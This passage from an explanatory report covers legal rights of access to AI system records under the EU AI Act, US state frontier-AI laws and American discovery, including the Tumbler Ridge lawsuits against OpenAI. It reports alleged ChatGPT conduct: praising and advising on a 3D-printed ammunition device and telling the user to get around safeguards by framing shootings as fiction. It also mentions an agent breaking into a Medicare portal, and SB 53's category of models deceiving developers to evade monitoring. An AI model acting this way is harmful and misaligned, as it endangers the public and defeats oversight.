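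Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses credit, and the decision seriously affects someone. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. The organisation that used the system has to provide the explanation, so a bank can't send a customer to the developer, but the article doesn't give the customer a right to the underlying records.

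These rights may change. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

In the United States, the electrician would have narrower rights, but she could use them to find one of the faults quickly. Lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit and, if they relied on a credit report, name the bureau that supplied it. She could then get a free copy of the report and dispute the default, but the report would not show the bank's old policy.

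### What European regulators can demand

The AI Act has rules to ensure that records exist when a regulator asks for them. Most of these rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many systems used in credit, hiring, education and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. The Act calls the developer a "provider".

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
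| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 18 | The developer keeps the technical documentation for ten years after release | The same dates |
| 19 | The developer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, and reports serious incidents to the developer and the authorities | The same dates |
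| 73 | The developer reports serious incidents to the authorities | August 2, 2026, on paper |
| 86 | The deployer explains its decision to the person affected | August 2, 2026, on paper |

The first four duties were also due in August 2026, but in July the EU amended *Article 113* to postpone them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations among the reasons. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the regulation also clarified a grace period for older systems. Under the Act, high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

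The last two duties are in parts of the Act that the EU did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date. But both duties concern "high-risk" systems, and the EU did postpone the rule that defines them. A company could therefore argue that it has nothing to report or explain until December 2027. I think this argument has a fair chance of succeeding, though a regulator could answer that the EU would have postponed the two articles if it had wanted to delay these duties.

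Once they apply, these rules would help with several problems from earlier sections. For example, if logs had to be kept for at least six months, the log of the electrician's refusal would still have existed when she made her late complaint. The technical documentation must include the main design choices, the reasons for them, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. An investigator would want these records to establish what a developer knew.

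Six months is still short compared with the three years an injured person has to sue. The man from Hamburg could easily spend six months recovering and looking for a lawyer.

Article 73 sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm, which Sidhu and colleagues list as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The developer must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. Without this rule, a company could fix a fault before reporting it, and nobody would then be able to reproduce it.

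European regulators can also get more information than a company chooses to report. The Act gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data where they need it for their work, and to its source code if other ways of checking the system have failed. No other outsider in this section has such broad legal powers. Using these powers depends on a regulator having enough staff and deciding that the case is important enough.

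### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have laws on the most advanced AI models, but they require reports of only a few kinds of incident. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that it covers:

- somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
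- a catastrophic risk results in harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

The developer must notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

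Hardly any of the harms in earlier sections would qualify. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, but nobody was hurt. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic" risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as through chemical weapons. A chatbot encouraging one person's suicide would not meet that definition, and calling it a "loss of control" would stretch the phrase.

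New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version of the act covered only critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version uses California's definition instead, so developers may have to report a model's deception before it hurts anyone.

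Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits might uncover a fault that a developer has missed or hidden, but an injured person would have no say in what the auditors examine.

### What incident reports contain about causes

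The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a template for reports under Article 73. The Commission published it as a draft and took comments until November 2025. The first report must describe what went wrong, the effects and the "likely causality". The final report must give the developer's evaluation of "possible root causes/causative factors" and its conclusion. The plural is sensible because it lets the developer report both faults in the electrician's refusal.

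The form has fields for the software version, serial number and batch number, but not for the system prompt, retrieved documents or logs. A regulator would therefore receive the developer's explanation without the evidence needed to check it, and would have to request that evidence separately.

On the OECD's form, reporters tick boxes for the possible links between the system and the harm. Ticked boxes are easier to count across thousands of reports, but they give less detail about each incident.

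The third proposal comes from Dixon and Frase at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, a report should cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. That summary doesn't list cause as a separate item, though the technical data and context could help someone else work it out. The proposal also covers near misses, so investigators could learn about a weakness before it hurts anyone.

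| Template | How it deals with cause | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The developer's own written account, first provisional and then final | Logs, prompts and retrieved documents, to check the account |
| OECD | A list of possible links, of which the reporter may tick several | The reasons for each tick |
| CSET | Technical data and context, with no separate item for cause in the summary | Somebody to analyse the data |

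The Commission's template states that submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or contributed to the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes a similar assurance in the Commission's separate template for the most capable general-purpose models. These assurances should make companies more willing to report, but they also mean that a report by itself proves little.

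Injured people have no general right to see any of these reports. European authorities must protect confidential information, and the AI Act doesn't require them to send the victim a copy. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027. An injured person who sues may be able to get a report from the company. In Europe, a report that the developer has filed is evidence at its disposal, so the man from Hamburg could ask the court to order the developer to disclose it.

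### Claimants in American courts

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. In federal courts it covers anything relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. The parties can also demand documents from people and companies outside the lawsuit, and question witnesses under oath. They can therefore obtain internal emails, complaints and test results that no incident report would include. But discovery is slow and expensive. A company also has to produce only what it controls, which is why the claimants in *Mobley v. Workday* could not get applicants' data from Workday.

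If a company loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them when it should have expected a lawsuit, and nothing can replace them, a US federal court can order measures to make up for the loss. The court can assume that the records were unfavourable to the company only if the company intended to keep them from the other side. Under the new EU rules, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence, whatever the company intended.

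The claimant sees documents through discovery, which usually takes place in private. Once a party files a document with the court, the public can generally read it unless a judge agrees to seal it. A journalist or researcher who isn't part of the lawsuit has no right to discovery and depends on what the judge leaves unsealed.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI has said that it banned her account in June 2025, but that she continued using ChatGPT through a second account. The company did not alert the police to the banned account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" about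 this.

Survivors and witnesses of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to keep the shooter's ChatGPT logs secret. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them as a whole, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. She wrote that a "blanket" request was particularly inappropriate because news reports had already made many of the conversations public.

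| OpenAI's ground for secrecy | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| The Canadian police are still investigating the shooting | The police had not asked the court to seal anything |
| British Columbia's privacy law | OpenAI made only a "vague reference" to it. Nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month, and its government opposed sealing |
| The Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications | OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT |

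In both of the first two failures, OpenAI relied on the interests of other people who either had not asked for secrecy or opposed it. A judge can easily test such an argument, as Corley did, by waiting to see whether those people come forward.

The third ground could matter well beyond this case. American courts have generally held that the Stored Communications Act prevents claimants from using a civil subpoena to get the contents of someone's messages from an email or social media company. If the Act covered chatbots, developers could use it to withhold conversations from claimants like the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was harmed by another person's chatbot use. Corley found only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applied, so another company could still raise it with better arguments.

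Corley did allow some redactions. The claimants had asked to hide conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. These will stay out of the first release, due on December 8, and the two sides have 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for sealing them. The claimants also wanted to hide possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused, because a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. I think both decisions were right. Bomb instructions are dangerous whoever reads them, and the public can judge ChatGPT's conduct without them, but it needs to see how the chatbot replied to a troubled young person.

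The release should let outsiders check journalists' reports against the parts of the logs that become public. The Canadian Press describes two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, one of which quoted several unnamed sources. According to the articles, ChatGPT called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute", advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. The advice about the device may stay hidden.

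To judge whether OpenAI was negligent, the court will need to know why the company banned the first account, who considered calling the police, what rule they followed and how the second account went unnoticed. The answers would be in the company's internal alerts, messages and policies, not in the logs. The claimants can seek these internal records in discovery.

Corley's order settles only what the public may read. No court has decided whether OpenAI was negligent or whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

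### Who can get which record

The table lists what each party can obtain in principle, assuming that somebody kept the record and that the AI Act's postponed duties already apply.

| Record | Injured person suing in the EU | Person refused by an automated decision in the EU | EU regulator, for high-risk systems | State regulator in the US | Claimant in a US court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | By court order | Their own personal data | Yes | Only what an incident report includes | Yes |
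| Version records and change logs | By court order | No | Yes | Only what an incident report includes | Yes |
| Build records | By court order, with protection for trade secrets | An explanation of the logic, but no documents | Yes, including training data | Little | Yes, usually under a protective order |
| Test results and warnings | By court order | No | Yes | Summaries of tests for catastrophic risk, and reports of critical incidents | Yes, unless privileged |
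| Design and release documents | By court order | No | Technical documentation, including reasons for the main design choices | The developer's safety framework | Yes, unless privileged |
| Data about other people | By court order, if proportionate to their privacy | No | Yes, where needed for its work | No | Yes, from whoever controls them |
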